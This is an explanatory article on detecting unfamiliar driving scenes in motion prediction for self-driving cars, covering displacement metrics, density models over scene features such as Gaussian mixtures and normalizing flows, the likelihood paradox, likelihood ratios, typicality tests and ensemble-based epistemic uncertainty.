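# Detecting Unfamiliar Driving Scenarios in Motion Prediction with Bayesian Uncertainty and Likelihood-Based Model Selection

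## What motion predictors do and when a scene is unfamiliar

Motion prediction is the part of a self-driving car's software that estimates where nearby vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians will go over the next few seconds. It takes input from perception, which detects and tracks those road users, and passes its forecasts to planning, which chooses the car's path. *Shifts* (Malinin, Gal and colleagues, 2021) explains that a planner needs forecasts because a car takes time to change speed, and sudden changes may be uncomfortable or even dangerous for the people inside.

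Most motion predictors today are neural networks trained on recorded traffic. They do well on traffic that resembles the recordings, but in other traffic their accuracy can fall sharply while their output looks as orderly as before. Wrong predictions have already led to vehicle recalls. Researchers have therefore looked for signals that a scene is unfamiliar, so that the car can drive more cautiously, ask a remote operator for help or switch to a different predictor.

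### One junction, several possible paths

A car may approach a T-junction along the stem without indicating while a self-driving car approaches along the bar. The predictor has to output the likely paths of the car on the stem.

A motion predictor takes recent tracks and a map as input. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) describes a typical dataset, the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which comes from six US cities. Each track records a road user's position, size, heading and velocity ten times per second. The map represents lane centres, road edges, crosswalks and stop signs as chains of points, and includes the state of the traffic lights. The paper's baseline networks used one second of history to forecast the next eight. Argoverse 2, as described in *Foresight in Motion* (2025), provides five seconds of history and requires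 a six-second forecast.

Nearly all current predictors then work in two stages, which Li, Zhu and Liu (2024), in *DECODE*, write as

$$h = \mathcal{E}(x;\phi), \qquad y \sim \mathcal{D}(h;\theta).$$

Here the encoder $\mathcal{E}$, with learned parameters $\phi$, turns the scene $x$ (tracks and map) into a list of numbers $h$, the scene features. The decoder $\mathcal{D}$, with learned parameters $\theta$, turns $h$ into future paths $y$. The sign $\sim$ means that the decoder gives a distribution over paths instead of a single path.

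The predictor in Wiederer, Schmidt and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Out-of-Distribution Detection and Uncertainty Estimation for Trajectory Prediction*, is a good concrete case. For each road user, its encoder gathers the tracks and lane segments within a fixed radius and condenses them into one vector $h$. For the car on the stem, $h$ would reflect its braking, the end of the lane ahead and the traffic on the bar, though no single number in $h$ need stand for any of these. The decoder then produces $K$ candidate paths. Each path is a series of bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions, one per time step, with the predicted position at the centre and a width for the expected spread. The decoder also gives each path a raw score $a_k$, and a function called the softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

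$$\pi_k = \frac{e^{a_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{a_j}}.$$

At the T-junction, a sensible output might be a left turn and a right turn, each with a probability of about 0.5. A single path would be much worse. Malinin and colleagues show that if a predictor minimises its probability-weighted average error, its best answer at a T-junction is a path straight ahead, between the two turns, where there is no road.

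### Scoring a prediction

Once the car has actually moved, its true path gives something to measure against. The average displacement error (ADE) of one predicted path is its mean distance from the true path over all time steps, and the final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last step:

$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert s_t - s_t^{*}\rVert, \qquad \text{FDE} = \lVert s_T - s_T^{*}\rVert,$$

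where $s_t$ is the predicted position at step $t$ and $s_t^{*}$ the true one. The usual headline figures, minADE and minFDE, take the smallest value among the $K$ predicted paths. Suppose the car on the stem turns right, and the predictor has offered one right turn and one left turn. Positions are in metres, to the right and ahead of where the car started.

| Path | After 1 s | After 2 s | After 3 s | ADE | FDE |
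|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True path | (0, 5) | (3, 9) | (8, 10) | | |
| Predicted right turn | (0, 6) | (4, 9) | (12, 10) | 2.0 m | 4.0 m |
| Predicted left turn | (0, 5) | (−3, 9) | (−8, 10) | 7.3 m | 16.0 m |

The predicted right turn is off by 1, 1 and 4 metres, an average of 2.0 metres. The left turn is off by 0, 6 and 16 metres. So minADE is 2.0 m and minFDE is 4.0 m.

This calculation does not use the probabilities. If the predictor had assigned 0.9 to the left turn and 0.1 to the right, minADE would still be 2.0 m, but the probability-weighted error would be about 6.8 m. Ettinger and colleagues criticise minADE for this, and because it improves artificially when a predictor outputs more paths. It is still the most common metric in this literature, so most of the errors reported for motion predictors do not reflect the probabilities assigned to the paths.

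The same work tested a rule that extends each vehicle's current velocity for eight seconds, which gave an error of 11.0 m. A small neural network using the tracked vehicle's own history reached a minADE of 2.63 m with six paths, and 1.34 m when it also used the map, the traffic lights and the interactions between road users.

### Four kinds of difficult scene

All such figures depend on the assumption that the test scenes resemble the training scenes. This assumption fails under distribution shift, when the scenes a predictor is used on differ, as a collection, from those it was trained on. An unfamiliar scene, usually called out-of-distribution in the literature, is a single scene that would be unlikely under the distribution behind the training data. There are four cases to distinguish, and only three of them involve unfamiliarity.

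A new place is the easiest to study, because researchers can train on one dataset and test on another. Westny, Axelsson and colleagues (2026) did this with 24 datasets, or 552 train-test pairs, in *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings*. They also trained a separate network to turn scenes into feature vectors, and measured how far apart the datasets were in that space. The further the test data were from the training data, the larger the minADE, with a rank correlation of 0.81 (1 would mean the two orderings agree perfectly). Some of this reflects crude differences, since the datasets range from pedestrian plazas to motorways, but average speed alone gave a weaker correlation of 0.62.

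The divergence between two datasets depends on the direction in which it is measured. The Waymo data cover the smaller nuScenes dataset well, with a divergence of 358, but coverage in the reverse direction is very poor, with a divergence of 36,602. Whether a scene is unfamiliar therefore depends on the training set, and if that set is broad, even a city absent from it may contain few unfamiliar scenes.

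Prediction errors can be large when a scene differs greatly from the training data. *Lane-Aware Graph Attention Network for Multi-Vehicle Trajectory Prediction in Expressway Merge Zones* (2026) applied a model trained on US motorway recordings, unchanged, to a merge section of a Chinese expressway. The average error was 10.78 m at a three-second horizon, far too large for planning a merge. *Adaptive Prediction Ensemble* (2024) also reports sharp drops in performance, even when the input format is identical, and gives cases in which a simple rule-based predictor beats the neural network.

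The effect of new weather is harder to isolate. Snow changes how people brake and turn, and it can degrade the sensors. If a predictor's input is only tracks and a map, snow affects it only through altered movement and noisier tracks. In the driving part of the *Shifts* benchmark, from the Russian company Yandex, the training scenes come from Moscow in dry weather, and the shifted test scenes come from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor, with rain and snow included. For a single baseline network, minADE rose from 0.83 m on familiar test scenes to 1.08 m on the shifted ones. Because the standard split contains no wet or snowy Moscow scenes, these figures don't show how much of the increase is due to the weather and how much to the city.

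A scene can contain new behaviour even when the training data cover the road thoroughly. An extreme example is a driver going the wrong way down a motorway, and a milder one is a local habit about who yields to whom. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (Wang, Lavoie and colleagues, 2025) lists such habits, new road geometries and new traffic densities among the things a finite dataset will miss.

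The remaining case is the T-junction when the training data contain thousands of similar junctions. The scene is familiar, but the predictor still cannot determine which way the car will turn.

This last contrast is between epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model's lack of knowledge and could be reduced with more data, and aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the scene. More recordings of the T-junction would give a more accurate share of drivers who turn left, perhaps 48% instead of 50%, but the next driver's choice would remain just as uncertain. On the Chinese expressway, further training on roughly 729 vehicles from a different section cut the three-second error from 10.78 m to 2.52 m, so most of the original error came from missing knowledge. Real scenes often contain both kinds of uncertainty (an unfamiliar roundabout also has several exits), and the boundary between them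 depends on the predictor's inputs. If the car on the stem is indicating but the tracks do not record indicator lights, its turn will look random, even though recording the lights would make it easier to predict.

### Why the path probabilities do not help

The predictor's probabilities are a poor guide to whether a scene is unfamiliar. The softmax depends only on the differences between raw scores, so scores of 5 and 3 for two paths give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, and so do scores of −5 and −7. The probabilities compare the candidate paths only with each other and must sum to one, which leaves no share for the possibility that every candidate is wrong. If the car on the stem stops and reverses, both predicted turns are wrong, but the predictor may still assign 0.88 to one of them.

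An even split is no better as a warning, since 0.5 and 0.5 is the right output at a familiar T-junction. *ModeSeq* (2024) doesn't require confidences to sum to one, but its stated reason is that only their relative ranking matters, so they still don't give an absolute measure of trust. More generally, *Stochasticity in Motion* (Distelzweig, Look and colleagues, 2024) states that most current predictors model only aleatoric uncertainty. The *Shifts* benchmark accordingly has predictors output both a probability for each path and a separate uncertainty score for the whole prediction.

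### Two questions and one way to count

A detector of unfamiliar scenes gives each scene a score, and a higher score means a stranger scene. The standard measure of its quality is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen shifted scene scores above a randomly chosen familiar one. For example, if three shifted scenes score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four familiar scenes score 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, there are twelve pairs to compare. The shifted scene at 0.9 scores above all four familiar scenes, and those at 0.6 and 0.4 each score above all but the one at 0.7. The shifted scene therefore scores higher in ten of the twelve pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.0.

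The same count works if the two groups are badly predicted and well predicted scenes, but it is easy to confuse whether a scene is unlike the training data with whether the prediction will be wrong. A car driving straight down an empty road in a new city is easy to predict even though the scene is unfamiliar, and a model may predict an unusual turn badly even at a familiar junction. Malinin and colleagues warn that splitting scenes into familiar and shifted may not separate those a model handles well from those it handles badly. For this reason, Wiederer and colleagues build separate modules for novelty and expected error, and argue that a car should take care when either gives a high value.

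There is evidence that the best signal for detecting unfamiliar data can differ from the best signal for detecting poor predictions, though the clearest example in *Shifts* comes from its weather-forecasting task. Ten models predicted air temperature, and the test data included climates absent from training. Disagreement among the models, a measure of epistemic uncertainty, separated shifted from familiar data with an AUROC of 0.80, against 0.66 for total uncertainty. Total uncertainty was slightly better at telling acceptable forecasts from bad ones, scoring 52.4 out of 100 against 50.4 for disagreement. Temperature is a far simpler quantity than a path through traffic, so the sizes of these gaps may differ in motion prediction. Even so, testing whether a signal detects unfamiliar data is no substitute for testing it against actual errors.

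Detecting unfamiliar scenes can also help developers choose between models. The expressway result shows how much a specialised model, one adapted to a single domain such as merges or roundabouts, can improve on a model trained elsewhere. But when Westny and colleagues fine-tuned predictors on a second dataset and retested them on the first, performance generally fell more the further apart the two datasets were, though this pattern is based on only 20 pairs. Training one general model on everything avoids some of this loss, but Li and colleagues argue that it may dilute local detail by blending the biases of many datasets. They still want a general model for conditions that no specialised model covers, so their University of Michigan system, DECODE, keeps both kinds and must choose between them from the scene alone, without a label such as "roundabout".

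## Measuring familiarity with a density model of the scene features

A density model is one way to make that choice. It assigns a density to every possible input, high where training examples lie close together and low where they are sparse, so a low value marks an unfamiliar scene. Because a density is probability per unit of volume, it can exceed 1, and a value such as 0.02 means little unless compared with the values of other scenes. Densities over many numbers can be extremely small or large, so researchers usually work with the logarithm, called the log-density or log-likelihood.

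Both DECODE and the earlier system of Wiederer and colleagues fit the density model to the scene features $h$ instead of to the tracks and the map.

### Why features, and what they lose

Li and colleagues give three reasons for this choice. First, a raw scene mixes tracks and map lines, which $h$ summarises in one abstract form. Second, the encoder has learned to focus on what matters for prediction. Third, their density model is a normalizing flow, whose invertible steps are hard to design for raw scenes. An invertible step must output as many numbers as it takes in, but the number of road users varies between scenes. DECODE's map input alone can contain 700 lines of 20 points each, whereas $h$ has 256 numbers.

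The second reason has a drawback, because an encoder trained to predict paths can lose details that did not help in its training scenes. If two scenes $x_1$ and $x_2$ have the same features, $\mathcal{E}(x_1)=\mathcal{E}(x_2)$, then every density model over $h$ gives them the same score, however well it fits. Researchers call it feature collapse when an encoder maps unfamiliar inputs to the same features as familiar ones.

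The wrong-way driver could be such a case. If every car in the training data follows the direction of its lane, the lane direction adds nothing to what the car's velocity already provides, and the encoder can drop it without predicting any worse. A car going the wrong way would then get the features of an ordinary car, and the scene would look familiar. Wiederer and colleagues also limit their encoder's radius to 50 metres by design, so anything strange beyond that has no direct effect on the score.

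How much an encoder discards probably depends on the variety of its training data. Wiederer and colleagues train theirs on the same Moscow scenes that define what counts as familiar. DECODE's encoder is trained on 487,000 varied Waymo scenes, and the density models for roundabouts or motorways are fitted afterwards. Training an encoder to predict many kinds of traffic should lead it to preserve more of the differences between them. Li and colleagues found that roundabout, motorway and intersection scenes form separate clusters in $h$, so the encoder preserves at least those differences. Neither paper tests whether its encoder also preserves what distinguishes rarer kinds of unfamiliar scenes.

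### A mixture of Gaussians

Wiederer and colleagues first train the encoder and decoder as usual. They then freeze both, so that adding a detector can't change the predictions, and collect the feature vector $h$, 128 numbers long, of each road user in the training data. To these vectors they fit a Gaussian mixture model, a weighted sum of $C$ bell-shaped distributions:

$$q(h) = \sum_{c=1}^{C} \phi_c\, \mathcal{N}(h \mid \mu_c, \Sigma_c).$$

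Here $\mu_c$ is the centre of component $c$, the covariance matrix $\Sigma_c$ describes its width and tilt, and the weights $\phi_c$ sum to one. The score for unfamiliarity is the negative log-likelihood,

$$\text{score}(h) = -\log q(h),$$

which is high where the mixture is thin.

One Gaussian may not be enough. Suppose a feature lies near 0 in motorway scenes and near 10 at junctions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. One Gaussian fitted to both groups would centre on 5, so its density would be highest where there are hardly any training scenes. A mixture of two equally weighted Gaussians, centred on 0 and 10, gives a scene at 0 a score of 1.6 and a scene at 5 a score of 13.4.

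The fitting uses an algorithm called expectation-maximisation. A simpler clustering method, k-means, supplies the starting clusters, and the algorithm then alternates between two steps. In the first, it computes how far each component accounts for each training vector $h_i$:

$$r_{ic} = \frac{\phi_c\, \mathcal{N}(h_i \mid \mu_c, \Sigma_c)}{\sum_{j} \phi_j\, \mathcal{N}(h_i \mid \mu_j, \Sigma_j)}.$$

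In the second step, it recomputes each component's weight, centre and covariance from all the vectors, with vector $i$ weighted by $r_{ic}$. A vector halfway between two equal components therefore contributes to both. No round can lower the likelihood of the training data. Wiederer and colleagues allow up to 100 rounds.

The density model is small and fast. With six components, it has 99,078 parameters, nearly all of them entries in the six 128-by-128 covariance matrices. Scoring takes 0.05 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, whereas an ensemble of five predictors would require running the whole predictor five times.

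Wiederer and colleagues fit the mixture only to familiar scenes, but they chose the number of components using shifted scenes too, which the method is supposed to detect without examples. They tried eight values between 1 and 16 and kept the one with the highest AUROC on a development set in which 9,569 of 36,605 scenes were shifted. This probably helped only slightly, since they tuned a single setting with eight options, and the final detector still did only a little better than guessing on the *Shifts* test scenes, with an AUROC of 0.57.

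### Normalizing flows

A mixture describes the training features with a few ellipsoids. Features may form curved or lopsided clusters that ellipsoids fit badly, so Li and colleagues chose a normalizing flow, which can learn distributions of any shape. A flow is an invertible function $f$ that turns $h$ into a list $z$ of the same length. Training adjusts $f$ until the transformed training features look like draws from a standard Gaussian, in which the numbers are independent and each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

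The density of $h$ then follows from the change-of-variables formula:

$$\log p_h(h) = \log p_z(f(h)) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial h}\right|.$$

The first term is the log-density of the transformed point under the standard Gaussian. The second corrects for the change in volume, using the determinant, which is the factor by which $f$ scales the volume of a small region around $h$. If $f$ doubles that volume, the same probability occupies half as much space around $h$ as around $z$, so the density at $h$ is twice the density at $z$.

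For a general function of 256 numbers this determinant would be expensive to compute. DECODE avoids the problem with affine coupling layers. Each layer splits the features into two halves, $h_a$ and $h_b$, copies the first and rescales and shifts the second:

$$h_a' = h_a, \qquad h_b' = s(h_a)\odot h_b + t(h_a).$$

Small neural networks compute the scales $s$ and shifts $t$ from $h_a$, and $\odot$ means elementwise multiplication. Because $h_a$ passes through unchanged, anyone with the output can recompute $s$ and $t$ and undo the layer, provided no scale is zero. The networks need not be invertible. The volume term is simple because the determinant is the product of the scales. The next layer swaps the roles of the halves, and DECODE stacks eight such layers.

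Suppose a flow has one layer and two features, and for $h=(1,3)$ the networks turn $h_a=1$ into a scale of 0.5 and a shift of −1. Then $h_b' = 0.5\times 3 - 1 = 0.5$, so $z=(1,0.5)$. The Gaussian term is $-\log 2\pi - (1^2+0.5^2)/2 = -2.463$ and the volume term is $\log 0.5 = -0.693$, which gives a log-density of about −3.16. The scene $(1,12)$ has the same first feature, and therefore the same scale and shift, but it maps to $z=(1,5)$.

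| Features $h$ | Scale, shift | $z$ | Gaussian term | Volume term | Log-density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | 0.5, −1 | (1, 0.5) | −2.463 | −0.693 | −3.156 |
| (1, 12) | 0.5, −1 | (1, 5) | −14.838 | −0.693 | −15.531 |
| (−1, 12) | 1, −12 | (−1, 0) | −2.338 | 0 | −2.338 |

The first two log-densities differ by 12.4, so the density of the second scene is about 240,000 times lower than that of the first. In the last row, the first feature is −1, so the networks output a different scale and shift, which make a second feature of 12 ordinary. The flow can therefore learn which features usually occur together, as well as which individual values are rare.

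Training minimises the average negative log-likelihood of the domain's scenes,

$$L_{\text{domain}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p_h(h_n;\omega),$$

where $\omega$ stands for the parameters of the coupling networks. Both terms of the density matter here. With the Gaussian term alone, the flow could reach the lowest loss by shrinking every scene onto the origin, where the Gaussian peaks. Shrinking drives the determinant towards zero and its logarithm towards minus infinity, which outweighs the gain.

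### Unfamiliar inputs with high likelihood

Both detectors rely on unfamiliar inputs getting low densities. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that this can fail badly. They trained a flow called Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then tested it on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. The house numbers got a higher likelihood than new CIFAR-10 photographs, averaging 2.39 bits per dimension against 3.46 (lower means more likely). A flow trained on pictures of clothing likewise assigned a higher likelihood to handwritten digits than to clothing, with 1.83 bits per dimension against 2.96.

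The whole distribution of likelihoods had shifted, so a few odd images can't explain this. Two other types of generative model behaved the same way. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained flows made almost no difference, and neither did using a flow whose volume term is the same for every input. However, a flow trained on house numbers does not assign higher likelihoods to the photographs.

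Nalisnick and colleagues trace much of it to variance. Suppose a density model is a standard Gaussian in one dimension and new data have the right mean but variance $v$. Their average log-density is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log 2\pi - \tfrac{v}{2},$$

which is −1.42 for data like the training set ($v=1$) and −1.04 for data bunched more tightly around the centre ($v=0.25$). The bunched data come from a different distribution and still score higher on average. House numbers and photographs have roughly the same mean pixel values, and the house numbers vary less in all three colour channels. When the researchers made images greyer, which reduces their variance, the likelihood rose. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) reports a related pattern, that the simpler an image is, the higher its likelihood tends to be. The equivalent in traffic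 might be a lone car creeping along a straight road, which could look familiar to a density model from any city.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, examined the coupling layers to find the cause. Large scales in a layer raise the likelihood, but they also push $z$ far from the origin, which lowers it, unless the shift cancels the value being scaled. A layer can therefore assign high likelihood when it can predict one half of the pixels from the other. In almost any image, a pixel resembles its neighbours, so a network trained on clothing can also predict the pixels of a digit. Later layers can also recover information about one half of the image that earlier layers encoded in the other half. The flow learns a general way to encode images, and it assigns the highest likelihood to plain images with large patches of one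 colour.

Recorded tracks have the same local regularity, because a car's position is easy to guess from its positions a tenth of a second before and after. A flow trained on raw tracks might therefore assign high likelihood to any smooth motion, even if it is unfamiliar. This is an extrapolation, since Kirichenko and colleagues tested flows on images and tables of measurements, and on the tables their flows did give familiar data the higher likelihood.

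They also prove that the training loss cannot rule the problem out. Given any bounded density and any finite list of unfamiliar inputs, there is another density that agrees with the first on every training example and is arbitrarily high on the unfamiliar inputs. Both have the same training loss, so the architecture and training procedure determine which one the flow ends up near. Flows have the capacity to separate the datasets, and they did so when the researchers trained them to raise the likelihood of one and lower that of another, but this training requires examples of the unfamiliar data in advance.

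### How far features solve the problem

Kirichenko and colleagues then fitted flows to features instead of pixels, as DECODE does. They passed CIFAR-10, SVHN and a collection of celebrity faces through an image classifier and used the 1,792 features it produced for each image. The flows trained on faces and on SVHN now separated their training datasets from the other two with AUROCs close to 1.0. Features helped less when the flow was trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN, the pair of datasets that had made the problem known. The SVHN images now had the lower average likelihood, but the two distributions overlapped heavily and the AUROC was 0.73.

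The classifier in this test was trained on ImageNet, a much broader image collection than any of the three. The experiment therefore supports fitting a narrow density on top of a broadly trained encoder, as DECODE does. It gives weaker support to the method of Wiederer and colleagues, which trains the encoder and density on the same data.

Fitting flows to features has since become common in other fields. *Multi-Flow* (2025), on inspecting industrial parts, uses a frozen feature extractor, citing the poor results of flows on raw images. *Safeguarding AI in Medical Imaging* (2025) takes feature vectors from a standard image network, rescales each to length one, and fits four coupling layers to them. The rescaling removes arbitrary differences in length, but it also removes the evidence of unfamiliarity if the feature vectors of unfamiliar scans differ mainly in length. Work on the underlying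 problem continues, and *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) approaches it through entropy.

### Why a perfect density would not settle it

All of this might suggest that better density models would eventually fix the problem. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that they would not. Their starting point is that the numbers describing an object are one arbitrary description among many. If an invertible function $g$ turns one description into another, no information is lost, and whether the object is anomalous should not change. Its density does change:

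$$p_{g(H)}(g(h)) = p_H(h)\left|\det\frac{\partial g}{\partial h}\right|^{-1}.$$

Where $g$ squeezes points together the density rises, and where it spreads them apart the density falls.

In the two-feature example, the log-density of the strange scene was 12.4 below that of the familiar one. Suppose a new set of features is identical near the familiar scene but squeezes the region around the strange one by a factor of a million. The log-density there rises by 13.8, from −15.53 to −1.72. This is higher than the familiar scene's −3.16, so the strange scene now looks more familiar. With more features, a much smaller squeeze in each direction is enough. With 256 features, squeezing each direction by 5% adds 13.1 to the log-density, which also closes the 12.4 gap.

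Training a motion predictor does not prevent this. The decoder can undo any invertible change to the features, so two predictors could output identical paths for every scene and still rank the scenes differently by density. Feature collapse is the limiting case, in which the features are squeezed so completely that the change cannot be undone.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that, for almost any way of scoring inputs, some invertible change of representation makes the true density equal to that score. They also prove that a change of representation can swap the densities of a chosen normal point and a chosen outlier, even if the overall distribution has to stay the same, for instance a standard Gaussian. They add that moving from pixels to features does not remove the problem, even when the features are few and carry only meaningful information.

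These constructions are designed to cause failures, so they do not show how often a real encoder distorts its features this much. Flows over features often work, as the experiment with the image classifier showed. Still, the argument shows that a good fit to the training features is not enough reason to trust the detector. Its success depends on how the encoder spaces familiar and unfamiliar scenes, which only a test on unfamiliar scenes can reveal.

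### Comparing two densities

Le Lan and Dinh see more promise in scoring an input with a ratio of two densities:

$$\text{LLR}(h) = \log p(h) - \log p_{0}(h),$$

where $p$ describes the familiar data and $p_0$ is a background model of inputs in general. A change of features multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels. The ratio also corrects for inputs that are likely under almost any model. Suppose a plain but unfamiliar scene has a log-density of −2 and a busy, familiar one −5. On density alone, the plain scene looks more familiar. If the background model gives them −1 and −9, the ratios are −1 and 4, and the order is right again.

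*Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) introduced this method for deep generative models and reports large improvements on images and genetic sequences. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) explains that the method's background model has the same form as the main one but is trained on inputs with added noise, which damages the meaningful content more than the background. The paper on input complexity makes a similar correction using an estimate of each image's complexity.

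Choosing the background is difficult because it amounts to a guess about what anomalies look like. *Distributional Uncertainty for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), which looks for unexpected objects in street images, makes this guess explicit in another way, by training on street scenes combined with images from an unrelated collection. In motion prediction, an obvious background would be a density fitted to a large mixed dataset such as Waymo's. The ratio would then indicate whether a scene looks more like a roundabout than like general traffic. For a scene far from both datasets, the ratio would be unreliable because both densities would be tiny and estimated without any nearby data.

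DECODE already benefits from the cancellation when it chooses between specialised models. It compares the densities that their flows assign to the same $h$, so the spacing of the features affects all of them equally. Le Lan and Dinh's objection still applies in full when DECODE judges that no specialised model fits, because that judgement depends on the densities themselves being low.

### Too likely to be typical

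Another approach uses a single density but changes which inputs count as normal. In a standard Gaussian with $d$ dimensions, the density is highest at the centre, yet almost all samples lie at a distance of about $\sqrt d$ from it. With 256 dimensions, this distance is about 16 with a standard deviation of about 0.7, so the samples form a thin shell. The density at the centre is $e^{128}$ times higher than in the shell, but the region around the centre is so small that samples practically never fall there. A density that is too high can therefore also be a sign that an input is unfamiliar.

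Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, turned this into a test. For a batch of $M$ inputs, it computes

$$\hat\epsilon = \left|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log p(x_m) - \hat{H}\right|,$$

where $\hat H$ is the average negative log-likelihood of the training data. A batch whose average is too far from $\hat H$ in either direction counts as unfamiliar. To set the threshold, the researchers draw many batches from familiar data held back from training and see how large $\hat\epsilon$ usually gets.

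With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of batches of two house-number images and every batch of ten, while wrongly flagging about 1% of familiar batches. With the flow trained on clothing, it flagged 14% of batches of two digit images and every batch of ten. It did worse with the flow trained on ImageNet, flagging only 2% of CIFAR-10 batches of two and 74% of batches of 25. With the flow trained on celebrity faces, the likelihoods of CIFAR-10 images coincided almost exactly with those of faces, so no test based on likelihood alone can separate them at any batch size.

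The test needs a batch of inputs, which is a serious limit for a car because it often has to judge a single scene immediately. Kirichenko and colleagues object that in most applications inputs don't arrive in groups that are all familiar or all unfamiliar. Driving is a partial exception, since a car that enters a new city will meet many unfamiliar scenes in a row. But successive moments of one scene are nearly identical, so ten of them provide much less evidence than ten separate images. The test might suit a slow judgement about a whole district better than a quick one about a car pulling out. It also doesn't resolve the problem raised by Le Lan and Dinh, who show that a suitable change in how the data are described gives every point the same density, so every point passes.

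Typicality does call into question an assumption of both driving systems, that higher density always means greater familiarity. *FlowGuard* (2026), which detects attacks on the intrusion-detection systems of energy networks, warns that whether high or low likelihood indicates an anomaly has to be calibrated for each dataset and model. In its data, the attacks had unusually low likelihood, so a lower limit was enough. For DECODE, the opposite error would be more serious, because an unfamiliar scene with abnormally high density under the roundabout flow would go to the roundabout model with full confidence.

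## Estimating the predictor's own uncertainty

A density model scores a scene without using the prediction. Another approach is to check how firmly the training data determine the prediction. Many different networks can fit the same recordings about equally well. If they all predict similar paths for a new scene, the recordings probably contain something like it. If their predictions differ, which one we get depends on accidents of training, such as the random values each network started with.

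### Averaging over many networks

Bayesian statistics expresses this idea as an average. Instead of settling on one set of network weights $\mathcal{W}$ (the parameters of the encoder and decoder together), a Bayesian method gives every possible set a probability in light of the training data $D$. This distribution, the posterior $p(\mathcal{W}\mid D)$, is high for weights that explain the recordings well. The prediction for a scene averages over all of them:

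$$p(y\mid x,D)=\int p(y\mid x,\mathcal{W})\,p(\mathcal{W}\mid D)\,d\mathcal{W}.$$

Distelzweig and colleagues point out that the data often favour no single set of weights, so a predictor that keeps only one set ignores equally good alternatives. But the integral runs over every weight in the network, and nobody can compute it exactly for a modern predictor. In practice, a handful of networks stands in for the posterior:

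$$p(y\mid x,D)\approx\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}p(y\mid x,\mathcal{W}_m).$$

A deep ensemble is the simplest source of such networks. Developers train the same predictor $M$ times, each time from different random initial weights, and average the $M$ networks' outputs to get the combined prediction for a scene. The training loss pushes the networks towards similar outputs only in scenes like the training data, so their outputs tend to differ more in other scenes. The method requires $M$ training runs, $M$ stored networks and $M$ passes for every prediction.

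Monte Carlo dropout needs only one training run. Dropout sets a random selection of a network's internal values to zero at each training step, so the network relies less on any one of them. Developers normally switch it off after training. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on and runs the network on the same scene several times, so each random selection, or mask, in effect defines a different network. Each mask still requires a separate pass. The masked networks also share their weights, so they may differ less than separately trained ones.

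Another approximation, variational inference, fits a simple distribution to the posterior. But not every "Bayesian" predictor averages over weights. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Motion Prediction with Variational Bayesian Mixture*, Lu, Cui and colleagues (2024) keep one set of weights and put the distribution over hidden variables that describe the manoeuvre and how it unfolds. They report that their model can distinguish unfamiliar data, but the spread of its predictions mainly describes the futures a scene allows, and the model does not compare alternative networks.

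### Splitting total uncertainty into two parts

A spread-out average prediction can mean that every member expects several outcomes, or that the members disagree. Distelzweig and colleagues separate the two with entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. For a few discrete outcomes it is $\mathbf{H}=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$, and it is zero when one outcome is certain. The split is

$$\underbrace{\mathbf{H}(y\mid x,D)}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{W}}\big[\mathbf{H}(y\mid x,\mathcal{W})\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{\mathbf{I}(y,\mathcal{W}\mid x,D)}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

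The total uncertainty is the entropy of the average prediction, and the aleatoric part is the average entropy of the members' predictions. The difference is the mutual information between the outcome and the weights, which measures how much knowing the right weights would help predict the outcome.

A simple example with two models and a junction with two possible turns shows the effect. Entropies use base-2 logarithms, so an even split between two outcomes has an entropy of 1.

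| Case | Model A (left, right) | Model B (left, right) | Average | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both split evenly | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Opposite answers | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Same confident answer | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |

The average prediction is the same in the first two rows, so only comparing the models distinguishes the familiar T-junction from a scene where the training data left the prediction undetermined. The last row shows that the epistemic part is zero whenever the models agree, even if both are wrong for the same reason. With $M$ equally weighted models, the epistemic part also cannot exceed $\log M$, or 1.58 bits for three models, so a small ensemble cannot distinguish between degrees of unfamiliarity beyond a certain point.

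Future paths are continuous, and no formula gives the entropy of a mixture of Gaussians. Distelzweig and colleagues therefore fit a mixture to the final positions that each member predicts and draw equally many samples $y_n$ from each mixture. Pooled together, the samples represent the average prediction, whose entropy is approximately

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\log \hat p(y_n),$$

where $N$ is the number of pooled samples and $\hat p$ is the average of the members' mixtures. The aleatoric part comes from the same calculation on each member's own samples and mixture.

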